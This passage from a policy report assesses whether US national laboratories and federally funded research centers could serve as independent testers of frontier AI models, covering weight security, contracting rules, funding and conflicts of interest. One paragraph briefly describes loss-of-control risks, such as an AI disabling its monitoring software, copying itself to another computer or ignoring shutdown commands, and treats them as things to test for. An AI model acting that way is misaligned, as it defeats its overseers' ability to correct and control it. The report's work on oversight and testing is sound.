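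Other people will also want to use the supercomputers. Grider told Vox that he was surprised by how fast scientists became dependent on the model on Venado. The three weapons laboratories have also built a prototype language model together, each training it on its own data and exchanging only the weights. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*, Si Hammond of NNSA says the agency will need to keep retraining models on classified data. That training could occupy a machine for weeks. DOE's Genesis Mission had 297 projects in its first year, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

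DOE has promised Commerce only its best effort to provide supercomputer time on request, so a model test has to compete with other work on the machines. A reserved tenth of one suitable machine would be more useful to a standing team than access to the world's fastest computer without guaranteed time. The team could lend its share to other users between tests if it could get the share back within a day or so.

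DOE already has something close to this for open-weight models. In May 2026, Argonne launched a service that runs Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models for researchers (Jamison, 2026, *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community*). Testers could use it for unclassified questions without worrying about theft of the weights, since anyone can download them.

### Should weapons laboratories hold the weights?

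Hosting unreleased models at the laboratories would put two of foreign spies' top targets, AI models and nuclear weapons information, in one place. CSIS argues that partnerships between AI companies and the laboratories create more opportunities for cyberattack. It accepts that weapons systems are on closed networks, but points out that these networks aren't immune to attack and that much of the supporting work happens in less protected areas, such as those where staff prepare data. A spy who broke into one of these areas to steal a company's model might also learn something about nuclear weapons.

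Its most worrying argument is that an intrusion into a weapons laboratory's systems could escalate in a way that the same intrusion at an office in San Francisco wouldn't. The intruder might only want commercial secrets, but officials could mistake the theft for reconnaissance of the nuclear arsenal and retaliate much more strongly.

CSIS also sees an advantage in this, because a foreign government that fears such a reaction may decide not to try. The laboratories' defenses push attackers toward easier targets, including the developers themselves. The developer keeps its own copy of the weights either way, probably on systems with many more users. If, to use invented numbers, a thief has a 5% chance of stealing the weights from the developer in a given year and a 0.5% chance of stealing them from the laboratory, the second copy raises the total risk only to about 5.5%. A well-guarded extra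 copy might therefore be acceptable, but it never makes the weights safer, so the test has to be worth the added risk.

If one laboratory held unreleased models from five developers, a single successful intruder could steal all five. The laboratory could reduce this risk by keeping each model on a separate system with separate administrators, or by hosting only one model at a time, but either measure would cost money and slow testing.

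The model could also be a danger. An agent able to find flaws in classified systems within hours shouldn't run on the same network as weapons data, even if everyone involved trusts the developer. Venado is now on a network for weapons research, so it is a bad place to test an agent's hacking ability. A small, separate machine holding nothing else of value would be much safer and would be enough to run the test.

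The laboratory can reduce most of these risks by hosting weights only for tests that need classified prompts or deep access to the model, and erasing them afterwards. But a permanent testing team has good reason to keep old models, either to rerun them when it improves a test or to find out whether a new model's dangerous ability was already present in the last one. A compromise would be to store old weights encrypted and offline, with the developer holding the key.

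## Does testing AI models fit their missions and the rules they work under?

A laboratory can't decide on its own to start testing AI models, even if it can keep their weights secure. An FFRDC may do only work that fits the role its sponsor has given it, and it needs the sponsor's consent before taking money from anyone else. These rules pose little obstacle to testing models for nuclear risks, but they are harder to satisfy for subjects further from weapons and energy. DOE has meanwhile made scientific discovery the main goal of its AI effort.

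### What work may a center accept?

The rules are in Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which currently has two versions. The official code still contains the older text, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. In 2025 the FAR Council began posting a rewritten version that each agency could adopt early through a class deviation, which is an agency-wide permission to depart from the code. The Department of Energy's *Part 35* (2025) reproduces the new text, and Bradley's *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06* (2025) issued a deviation for Commerce that covers the whole regulation. Virtually all agencies have done the same, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). On September 18, 2026, the Council proposed making the changes permanent, and it took comments until October 19 (ExecutiveGov, *FAR Council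 Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul*). It has set no date for a final rule, so the wording could still change.

Under the *FAR Overhaul*, any work an agency gives a center must fit the center's purpose, mission, general scope of effort or special competency. This is fairly loose, because the work only has to meet one of the four criteria. Los Alamos could use any of them to justify grading a model's answers about implosion. Testing whether an AI agent lies about its programming work would be harder to justify, but the lab's managers could argue that checking complex systems is one of its special competencies. A sponsor could probably find a justification if it wanted the work done, but the rule also gives it an easy reason to refuse.

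The rule against competing with private firms is stricter. A center may work for an agency other than its sponsor only when that agency can't get the work from the private sector. Its sponsoring agreement must also forbid it from competing with other organizations for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC. If CAISI advertised a contract to test models for hacking ability, Los Alamos couldn't bid. It could answer a request for information about its capabilities, unless DOE had forbidden that. RAND and MITRE could bid through the parts of their organizations that aren't FFRDCs.

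This matters more as private companies get better at testing. Scale AI has published a chemistry benchmark for government use, and Active Site ran a larger biology trial than Los Alamos did. A company that sells evaluations could reasonably complain if Commerce sent the same work to Livermore. Its complaint would be much weaker if the test used Restricted Data, because few companies could run one.

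The rewrite may also have made it harder for centers to work for AI developers. The older text allows a center to do work "for other than the sponsoring agency", which could include a company. The new text says "for agencies other than its sponsor", which literally covers only government customers. But it still defines a nonsponsor as any organization, inside or outside the government, that pays for specific work. Each sponsoring agreement determines whose money the center may take, and the new text lists other federal agencies, state and local governments, and nonprofits as examples. The change was probably only meant to make the English plainer, but a cautious laboratory lawyer might want DOE to confirm that before the laboratory signs a contract with OpenAI.

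Before a sponsor extends its agreement with a center, it must review whether it still needs the center and whether anyone else could do the job. It must also assess the center's objectivity, speed of response, knowledge of its field and cost. These criteria all concern the sponsor's own needs, so a laboratory that spent five years running excellent tests for Commerce might get little credit for them in DOE's review, unless DOE had made testing one of its own needs.

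### How could someone else pay for a test?

Commerce doesn't pay DOE for help with model tests, because under their 2024 memorandum each department covers its own costs. That may be enough when a few specialists join a test for a week, but a permanent team needs salaries every month. An outside agency or company can provide that money in three main ways.

An interagency agreement lets one federal agency buy work from another, usually under the Economy Act. Commerce or NSA would have to justify the purchase in writing and give DOE documents about possible competition with American industry. If DOE let the agency contract directly with the laboratory, the agency would also be responsible for following federal rules on competitive contracting.

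Strategic Partnership Projects is DOE's program for paid work its laboratories do for others. When the customer is a federal agency, an interagency agreement normally provides the money and the laboratory does the work as a partnership project. A developer can instead sign an agreement with the contractor that runs the laboratory. DOE has to approve the project, and it considers whether the work suits its missions, would disrupt its own programs or would compete directly with domestic companies.

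Under a cooperative research and development agreement, a company and a laboratory work on a joint project. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it can't give the company money. The company can contribute all of these and money.

| | Interagency agreement | Strategic Partnership Project with a developer | Cooperative research agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The agency that wants the test, and DOE | DOE, usually through its office at the laboratory | DOE |
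| Who pays | The agency that wants the test | The developer, normally at full cost | Both sides contribute, but only the developer can give the other side money |
| Who owns the results | The government generally gets the findings and can use them | The developer can usually own inventions and keep the data private | Each side usually owns what it invents, and the government keeps a license |
| Rough time to sign | Weeks if a broader agreement exists, otherwise months | Probably months the first time | Probably months the first time |

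In a model test, control of the report matters much more than patents. A developer that pays for a partnership project can usually treat the resulting data as its own property. In a cooperative agreement, the partners can keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years. Either arrangement could prevent the government from freely sharing a finding that its own laboratory made. Anyone using these contracts for safety tests should settle in advance which agencies will see the results.

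The times in the table are estimates and cover only the paperwork. OpenAI and Los Alamos needed another three to four months after signing their agreement to put a model on Venado. The 30-day window in the cyber order of June 2026 is far shorter, so negotiating a contract for each model won't work. The parties could instead sign one broad agreement and add a short work order for each new model, which would need to name only the model, the tests and the price.

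Even a broad agreement wouldn't let Commerce use expiring money to build up an emergency fund at a laboratory, because funds transferred between agencies under the Economy Act keep their original expiry date. A team that must be paid even in months with little testing would be safer with money that Congress gives directly to DOE for that purpose.

A laboratory can also pay for a small study itself, as Los Alamos did for its experiment with ChatGPT. But many scientists compete for internal research funding, and a proposal to repeat a routine model test will rarely be the most exciting.

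Agencies may find it easiest to use centers they already sponsor. Commerce sponsors the cybersecurity center that MITRE runs for NIST, and NSA has a mathematics and computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Neither agency needs another department's permission to give its own center suitable work. Using these centers could be quicker than going to a DOE laboratory, especially for cyber tests.

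### Which risks are part of DOE's job?

The Department of Energy published its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in October 2025, a month before Trump launched the Genesis Mission. The strategy is mostly about using AI, but it includes some testing. The table covers both the strategy and the duties that other agencies have taken on.

| Risk | Agency with the clearest role | How well it fits the DOE laboratories | Main difficulty |
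|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | DOE, through NNSA | Strong | No public order now requires a permanent testing system |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Commerce for unclassified tests, with help from DOE and others | Partial | Companies and other agencies can do much of the work |
| Attacks on the power grid | DOE's energy cybersecurity office | Partial | The existing testbeds mainly serve energy companies |
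| Other cyberattacks | NSA | Limited | NSA has its own experts and research centers |
| Loss of human control over AI | Commerce, but only on paper | Weak | No agency has a clear duty to test for it |

Testing models for nuclear risks is the only one of these tasks that clearly belongs to DOE. The department lists among its recent achievements an NNSA red-teaming capability for finding out how a model could help a terrorist group, or a country with a young weapons program, make progress toward a bomb. It also has its own AI models for nonproliferation work, which it describes as "critical for assessing nuclear-related risks of external proprietary models". Such a model might grade another model's answers inside a classified room, where commercial grading software wouldn't be available.

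The Department of Energy wrote this before President Trump rescinded the order to build a system for testing AI models for nuclear risks. The testing still fits the purpose of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) under the contracting rules, so NNSA could continue it without a new mission statement.

Testing AI models in chemistry and biology only partly fits the laboratories' role. They have the scientists, and the 2024 memorandum lets DOE run such tests. But Commerce leads the unclassified tests, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security also have relevant specialists. The competition rule matters here as well, because much of this work needs no secret information. The laboratories could probably contribute most by adding classified supplements to tests that others have written.

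DOE's grid security work is only a partial fit for testing frontier models. DOE is responsible for helping the energy industry defend itself, and its strategy includes an AI Assurance Testbed at Livermore, probably the one it launched as Mjölnir six months later. But Mjölnir serves utilities that want to use AI, and it wouldn't show whether a model could help someone cause a blackout. DOE could extend Stormbreaker, which uses simulated attacks, to unreleased models within its existing mission, but it would need access to the models and a reason to prioritize them over utilities' requests.

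NSA should lead general cyber testing because the cyber order already gives it the main role. Its parent, the Defense Department, also sponsors Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and MITRE's largest center. A Los Alamos team for testing models' ordinary hacking abilities would mostly duplicate what these institutions can do. A DOE laboratory would be more useful supplying the parts of the test that involve power stations or nuclear facilities.

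Testing for loss of control is much harder to fit within existing missions and rules. Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, for example by disabling the software that monitors it or copying itself to another computer. The 2024 memorandum assigns this danger to Commerce but doesn't require it to run tests. The cyber order covers only hacking, and NSPM-11 mainly covers AI that the government uses for national security. The Super Intelligence Force's planned report will discuss control, but someone would still have to run the tests.

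DOE has some useful experience through NNSA, which is funding mathematical work on how to verify AI-generated results. NNSA has also published the Trust Calibration Maturity Model, a method for judging how reliable an AI system is when mistakes could be disastrous. This work covers only part of the problem, because a model could give reliable answers about the strength of a metal part and still ignore an instruction to stop.

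DOE's plans may give it a better reason to get involved. It wants to expand laboratories in which AI plans experiments and automated equipment carries them out. Before putting an agent in charge of a furnace or a chemical synthesizer, a laboratory should test whether the agent obeys shutdown commands and reports its mistakes. Such testing is clearly within DOE's mission. Once a team had built the tests, it could use them on other agents with little extra work. The laboratories might therefore begin testing for loss of control as part of ordinary workplace safety, which would be a modest start but probably easier than asking Congress for a new mission.

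### Could sponsors change the missions?

The Federation of American Scientists thinks existing centers can't meet the Commerce Department's needs. Many of them work on AI, it argues, but for other purposes. The Software Engineering Institute does applied research to help the Defense Department adopt new capabilities. MITRE's cybersecurity center focuses on security and isn't charged with evaluating models generally. The large AI programs at Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley aim to use AI for scientific discovery.

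The group's case for a new center depends on this argument. A sponsor must verify that existing sources can't meet the need effectively before creating a center, so the proposal would fail if Los Alamos or the Software Engineering Institute could do the job. Besides safety testing, the group wants the center to help Commerce with technical standards, exports and export controls, and a weapons laboratory would be an odd choice for most of that work. Its description of Los Alamos is less convincing when the question is only who should test dangerous models, because the laboratory has already measured how ChatGPT affects novices in biology, and NNSA has spent more than a year testing Claude.

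Sponsors can change a center's mission, but under the *FAR Overhaul*, changing a center's basic purpose takes the same steps as creating a center. The sponsor has to show that alternatives are inadequate and have enough government experts available to judge the work. It also has to publish a notice at least 90 days before the contract action, inform the White House science office and get its agency head's approval. If Congress requires the change by law, the sponsor doesn't have to publish the notice.

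The paperwork for a new mission could therefore take as little as three or four months, compared with about 18 months for recent new centers. An existing center would also keep its buildings, clearances and staff. If testing fits the center's existing scope or a special competency, the sponsor can assign the work without going through these steps.

The requirement to look for alternatives applies to both plans, however. If the Defense Department wanted the Software Engineering Institute to become a general tester of frontier models, it would have to explain why private evaluators and the DOE laboratories couldn't do the job. The requirement for expert oversight could also be hard to meet. Reviewers need to know enough to notice when a center's test is poor, and they can't provide much oversight if almost everyone with that knowledge works at the center. In Commerce, the natural experts are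 at CAISI, which is small and has had trouble keeping a director.

A sponsor also has to want the change. Defense pays the Software Engineering Institute to solve military software problems, and would give up some of that work to help Commerce. The Federation of American Scientists cites earlier worries about mission creep at FFRDCs, and a panel of experts who thought the best sponsors choose the research objectives and let the laboratory decide how to reach them. Testing for Commerce would split the sponsor's role, because Commerce would set the objectives while DOE or Defense controlled the staff, renewed the agreement and set priorities.

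Commerce could avoid this by widening the mission of its own cybersecurity center. The center is small and specialized, but it could start with cyber and agent tests while DOE kept the nuclear ones. This seems like a reasonable compromise, and it would make the group's argument about existing centers weaker for cyber than for its other subjects.

### What priority would testing get under Genesis?

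Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and put DOE in charge. The department was to accelerate AI development, make better use of supercomputers and build a platform to speed up scientific discoveries. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, the mission's goals have since expanded to include several aims in quantum technology and doubling the productivity and impact of American research and development.

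About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission, and companies have offered computing and access to their models. The mission's director, DOE Under Secretary Darío Gil, describes it as "a decade-long endeavor" that Congress needs to adopt as its own.

Trump requested $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office in his fiscal year 2027 budget, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that would provide up to about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work in three DOE offices. That is 39% of the White House figure, though the comparison is rough because the White House request was for a single office.

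The two chambers still had to agree on a final amount when FedScoop published its report in late November. A temporary law, due to expire on December 11, kept DOE and the laboratories at the previous year's funding levels. Agencies generally can't start new programs under such a law, so this was a bad time to propose a permanent testing team. Gil told FedScoop that funding was limiting the mission's impact.

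For the coming year, Gil mentioned getting datasets ready for AI, upgrading scientific instruments, awarding more research money and training people, but not testing models for dangerous abilities. That isn't surprising, since Trump created Genesis to produce discoveries, and Gil has to persuade Congress that it is doing so.

A testing team with CAISI's annual budget of $10 million would use about 2% of the Senate's proposed ceiling. But Genesis already has hundreds of projects whose scientists want more money. A team that had to compete for Genesis money on its own would probably lose most years, because a new battery material is easier to justify at a budget hearing than a test that found nothing alarming.

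Tests that help scientists choose and use models should do better. The people running Genesis need to know which models make fewer mistakes in chemistry, whether an agent can run an instrument safely and whether outsiders can manipulate it. Those who run these tests will learn how to get the best performance out of new models, a skill that people testing for dangers also need. The companies in Genesis might also agree to supply models for safety tests through the same computer systems, which would avoid building a second set.

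Testers may not get access to the testing environments in DOE's strategy in time to use them. The department plans to grant researchers access through competitive, merit-reviewed applications. This is a fair way to choose among scientists with year-long projects, but a tester with 30 days to examine a model can't wait for a selection round. DOE also describes its largest supercomputers as a way to respond to national emergencies and priorities. It could use that authority to free a machine quickly after a disaster, but testers would need time on it before anything goes wrong.

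Testing AI models for nuclear risks has the best chance of lasting. NNSA needs to understand how AI affects the spread of nuclear weapons whether or not Genesis succeeds, and it already has experience with a commercial model. For chemistry, biology and the grid, DOE will probably lend experts when another agency asks and a project leader can spare them. A permanent team in those fields would most likely need its own line in DOE's budget, with wording that prevents managers from moving the money to Genesis projects.

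## Would their findings be independent?

A permanent testing team needs models from developers, money from a sponsor and permission to publish, and each of these gives someone a way to influence its findings. The institution that houses the team also has its own interests, such as protecting a popular AI program. A laboratory free of one kind of pressure could still give in to another. For example, it might take no money from OpenAI but be unable to publish a result about an OpenAI model because its sponsor objects.

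### Could a developer influence the test?

An FFRDC must be objective and free of organizational conflicts of interest. Under federal purchasing law, such a conflict exists when an organization's other activities or relationships might impair its objectivity or give it an unfair advantage over competitors. A center can therefore have a conflict even if all its results are correct.

The sponsor enforces this duty when it reviews the center before renewing their agreement. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025), the head of the sponsoring agency makes the final decision on renewal. Part 35 gives no role in that review to Congress, the public or the companies whose products the center tests.

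The Federation of American Scientists thinks FFRDCs would make good independent assessors under the cyber order of June 2026. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it argues that their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They therefore have no stake in whether the government decides a model is a "covered frontier model". Spending figures support this, since nonfederal sources paid for only about $500 million of FFRDC research in fiscal year 2025.

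The Federation names four centers, all of which work for the Defense Department: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and one of the centers run by the Institute for Defense Analyses. The Federation's argument is weaker for the DOE laboratories, which get little of their income from AI companies but have close ties to them.

Lawrence Livermore, for instance, began a pilot of xAI's chatbot Grok at the end of June 2025, according to FedScoop's *An Energy Department-run national lab is piloting xAI’s Grok*. The lab has used Grok to answer general questions, summarize information and create documents. The money is trivial, since a government-wide deal prices Grok at 42 cents per organization. But in early 2026, DOE's inventory of its AI uses still listed the department's pre-deployment testing and impact assessment of Grok as in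 progress. The risks of using a chatbot for office work may be small, but a laboratory that might test future xAI models for the government should probably finish testing Grok before its own staff use it.

Los Alamos runs an OpenAI model on its Venado supercomputer, and the Genesis Mission depends on AI companies much more broadly. FedScoop reported in November 2026 that the mission's industry partners had committed $2.5 billion in computing, model access, tokens (here, prepaid use of a model) and other contributions. That is more than five times the one-year funding Senate appropriators proposed for Genesis. The comparison is rough, because the companies may have valued their contributions at list price and may deliver them over several years.

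Suppose a laboratory finds that a supplier's model is dangerous, and the supplier then gives it fewer free tokens. Scientists who had built their projects around the model would complain to the laboratory's director. A director who expected this might ask the testers to soften their wording, even if the supplier never made a threat.

But the companies also need the laboratories. CSIS notes that developers are running short of high-quality training data, while the laboratories have decades of scientific records and can produce new data through simulations. Genesis also has many suppliers, and about 70 organizations now belong to its consortium, so a laboratory could replace some of what a company withdrew in retaliation.

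A developer's strongest influence over testers probably comes from controlling access to its unreleased models. The Commerce Department's testing agreements with developers are voluntary, so a company that disliked one report could delay handing over its next model. Every tester without a legal right to access has this problem, including private evaluators, and FFRDC status does not solve it.

There is no public evidence that a laboratory has softened a finding to please a developer. This is only slightly reassuring, because NNSA's results on Claude, the findings most likely to reveal such pressure, are secret.

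### Who pays for RAND's AI research?

RAND gets little of its money from companies. Its *How We're Funded* lists $2.9 million from the private sector in fiscal year 2025, compared with $32.2 million from foundations and $47.1 million from the Army. The dispute over its AI research is about the foundation money, particularly from one foundation.

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for technology policy training and a research fund, and another $10.5 million that October (Open Philanthropy, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*). Later gifts included $2.5 million in 2024, $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, and $2.5 million in May 2025 (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging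 Technology Initiatives (2025)*). These five gifts total $27 million. A separate $14 million gift went to biosecurity.

Open Philanthropy let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend all of these gifts. They are therefore separate from the agreements under which federal agencies sponsor RAND's four FFRDCs, and the FFRDC conflict rules don't appear to cover work that only the gifts pay for. Readers can check a RAND evaluation's funding statement to see whether the gifts alone paid for it.

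In late 2023, NIST was planning to work with RAND on AI safety. On December 14, a bipartisan group from the House Science Committee asked how NIST would fund and oversee its new AI Safety Institute, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). The lawmakers criticized NIST for not announcing a competition for the research grants. They also complained that outside groups doing AI safety research often hid behind secrecy, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*.

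NIST replied that it was considering a competitive process and had made no decisions. RAND said its report had gone through peer review, according to Techno Artists News (2023), a blog that reposted a version of the same story. Peer review at least partly addresses the complaint about quality, but not the one about competition, which concerned NIST's conduct.

The next day, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday responded that RAND's purpose was to research important topics and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded details in a letter accusing RAND of personal and financial ties to companies that would benefit from the order (Senate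 Commerce Committee, 2024). The letter described Matheny as a member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, but he had left the trust in December 2023. Anthropic said he left to avoid conflicts over policy.

The letter is partisan and also accuses RAND of helping to censor Americans. But its concern about the funder's investments is reasonable, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. In 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He no longer profits personally from the shares, but his charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

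These ties don't show that anyone changed a result, and RAND's published work is some evidence against it. A foundation worried about AI catastrophes might prefer alarming findings, but RAND's 2024 attack-planning experiment found no significant benefit from language models. Its 2025 paper was much more alarming. One inconvenient result can't rule out subtler influence, such as on which questions RAND chooses to study. If RAND tested Claude for the government, it would be sensible for someone who takes no money from this foundation to check the results.

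### What can a sponsor do with an unwelcome result?

A sponsor has more direct control over a center than any developer does. It controls the center's budget and choice of work, and it can require approval before the center publishes or can classify the findings.

In 2005, RAND's Arroyo Center gave the Army a secret report on how the government had planned for postwar Iraq, along with an unclassified version it hoped to publish. The report criticized the White House and the Defense Department as well as the Army, and the Army held back the unclassified version. The New York Times revealed this in February 2008, and RAND published a version of the study later that year. The researchers were independent enough to write an unwelcome report, but the Army kept it from the public for about three years.

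A three-year delay would make a frontier model test almost useless to the public, and even three months might be too long.

Classification is harder to challenge than a refusal to publish. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment, but someone who can't see a report can't tell whether officials followed that rule. Restricted Data is secret by law, so a laboratory couldn't publish the details of some nuclear-related tests of AI models even if officials wanted it to.

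*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) describes the limits on outside review under the cyber order. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Journalists and researchers can't get the results through freedom of information requests, and even the people who built the model may not learn them if they lack clearances. Hickok contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes criteria and outsiders can eventually review the records.

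Secret tests can still be useful even if Hickok's argument is right. NNSA could warn a developer about a dangerous answer, and it gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators without revealing the secrets behind it. Officials could stop an agency from using a model or brief members of Congress who have clearances. Hickok also accepts that a public benchmark would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect.

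A hospital can't use a secret finding to choose between two models, and an outside scientist can't use it to find a mistake in the test. The public also has little reason to believe an official who says a model is safe if the findings are secret. This is a bigger problem now that the White House has more control over the Commerce Department's testing center, since a laboratory's findings might reach the public only through officials who want AI companies to succeed.

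### Can DOE both promote AI and test it?

DOE has staked much of its reputation on AI. It leads Genesis, and according to CSIS, Congress gave it $150 million in 2025 to have its laboratories and industry create "transformational artificial intelligence models". A report that such models are dangerous could embarrass the people asking Congress for more money.

The laboratories' history includes a more serious version of this conflict. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. In 1964 it asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to update a 1957 estimate of the damage a severe reactor accident could cause. The possible damage was much greater because the new reactors were much larger. The commission never published the update and released the working papers only in 1973, under pressure from a freedom of information request.

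In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety regulation, while the laboratories went to a research agency that became part of DOE three years later. So the DOE laboratories come from the part of the commission that developed and promoted nuclear technology.

The comparison with AI has limits. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, which could license reactors, DOE can't approve or ban a model. If DOE played down a danger, the Commerce Department's center or NSA could still find it. The exception is nuclear weapons, DOE's strongest subject, where almost nobody else could check its results.

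Splitting the commission didn't completely solve the problem, because the new regulator still needed scientists. When DOE was preparing to seek a license for a nuclear waste repository, the regulator couldn't comfortably rely on laboratories that were working for DOE. In 1987 the regulator set up its own FFRDC, run by the Southwest Research Institute in Texas, to get independent advice. A Commerce Department center for testing AI could give the government a similar alternative to DOE. But Commerce promotes American exports, including AI, so it would have a conflict of interest too.

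An institution's interests can also push it to exaggerate a danger. A weapons laboratory that found a frightening ability in a new model could use the finding to ask for a larger testing budget. The Los Alamos newsletter overstated the results of the laboratory's ChatGPT experiment. The exaggeration was small and probably innocent, but it shows why testers shouldn't let a publicity office summarize their results.

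The contractor that runs a laboratory may also have commercial interests. Honeywell owns the company that operates Sandia and sells industrial control systems. If Sandia tested whether an AI agent could break into such systems, a result involving a Honeywell product would be awkward. Part 35 helps by requiring a center within a larger company to be autonomous or a separate operating unit, but Sandia should probably also let another laboratory choose the equipment for the test.

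### The Aerospace Corporation

The Aerospace Corporation is an FFRDC that has checked other organizations' work for decades. The Air Force helped establish it in 1960 to advise on missile and satellite engineering. Before a national security launch, its engineers independently analyze the rocket and tell the government whether they think it is ready. Its government sponsor has a strong reason to want bad news early, because it loses an expensive satellite if the launch fails.

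During the 1990s the Air Force relied more on its contractors and reduced independent oversight, including some of Aerospace's work. Between August 1998 and May 1999, six American launches failed, including three consecutive Titan IV launches carrying military or intelligence satellites. A review led by Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general, recommended clarifying the government's responsibility for launch success and strengthening independent reviews.

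The evidence doesn't show that the cuts caused the failures. The other three launches were commercial and so outside Aerospace's usual job, and the Titan rockets had still gone through independent checks. In the third Titan failure, someone had entered a number in the flight software with the decimal point in the wrong place. Outside checkers had verified the number in the design, but not the one loaded into the rocket. For AI, the equivalent mistake would be to test an early version of a model and assume that the results apply to the version the developer releases.

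The case shows that a government can use an FFRDC as a regular checker and value its objections. The arrangement may not work as well for AI, because the Air Force itself bore the loss when a launch failed, whereas if DOE missed a biological danger in a model, most of the harm would fall on other people.

### When should a public body do the testing?

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine systems for auditing risky industries to work out who should evaluate advanced AI. The systems were mostly American and covered areas from aviation safety to company accounts. The paper looks separately at who develops a test, who collects the evidence and who judges it, since different organizations can do each part.

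One proposed method for choosing an auditor starts with how critical the test is. This depends on how badly outsiders could be hurt if something went wrong, how uncertain the risks are, how much it costs to verify the company's claims and how sensitive the information is. High scores favor a public body or an auditor appointed by one, because independence then matters more than speed or cost. The second step is to ask who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access to do the work, and the third is to match the test to a suitable auditor.

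| Kind of test | Who should do it, according to Stein and colleagues | What this could mean for the laboratories and centers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial tests of critical risks that need deep access to the model | A public body, with experts it appoints | NNSA and its laboratories test nuclear risks |
| Standard benchmarks that need only ordinary access | Private evaluators could do many of them, with public oversight | A center checks a sample of the results |
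| Audits of a developer's management and security | Mostly private auditors, with public oversight | Centers help only when the work involves sensitive information |

A federally funded research center doesn't fit neatly into Stein and colleagues' categories. It has the clearances of a public body, but its staff work for a contractor, so it most resembles a government-appointed auditor. Stein and colleagues rate such auditors as potentially very independent, but warn that many have conflicts of interest in practice, for example because they also do consulting work. The national laboratories' partnerships with AI companies are a similar problem.

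Their case for public testing depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. They scored each industry from 1 to 3 on seven conditions, including most of the ones above, public interest and market concentration. Cybersecurity at nuclear plants averaged 2.66 and aviation 2.43, while accounting and radio devices each averaged 1.43. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. At the low end, it would seem to need public auditors only slightly more than finance, which scored 1.5, and at the high end, more than nuclear plants do. A nuclear weapons test is easier to classify, because the possible harm is enormous and much of the information is secret.

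Stein and colleagues don't measure whether the nine auditing systems worked well. They assume that a system is effective when the auditors suit the conditions, and they acknowledge that their evidence can't prove this. They describe public bodies as heavily involved in aviation, for example, but the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019. A public body can be formally in charge and still depend on the company for most of its information.

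To avoid this, they want public bodies to have their own technical staff and extensive access to models. They estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of people for AI audits, with up to a dozen working on a single threat. These are rough figures based on the size of regulators in other industries, but the Commerce center's $10 million budget couldn't pay for hundreds of specialists. The laboratories could supply some of them, if the government could limit their conflicts of interest.

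### Could Los Alamos and Livermore check each other?

Scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore already review each other's nuclear weapons designs. The government founded Livermore in 1952 partly to give Los Alamos a competitor.

In 2006, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore reported a result that was inconvenient for their sponsor, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). NNSA wanted to build a large new factory for plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, and earlier estimates had suggested that existing pits might last only 45 to 60 years. The two laboratories studied how plutonium ages and found that most pits should last at least 85 years. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, reviewed the work at Congress's request and found that most types should last more than 100 years. NNSA published the conclusion, although it weakened the case for building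 the factory quickly.

A model test could work much the same way. Los Alamos and Livermore would each write their own prompts, elicit the model's abilities separately and submit their results before seeing the other's. Outside scientists with clearances could then examine any disagreement. Two teams cost about twice as much as one, so this is probably worth doing only for the most serious risks.

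The benefit of a second team depends on how different the two teams are. Suppose each has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. But if half of each team's misses come from a shared cause, such as the same poor software for running agents, both will miss it about 11% of the time. The teams should therefore use different tools where they can.

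Los Alamos and Livermore also share a sponsor, NNSA, so using both gives little protection against pressure from it. To guard against that pressure, one of the teams should come from a center with a different sponsor, such as Lincoln Laboratory, provided its staff can get access to the necessary secrets.

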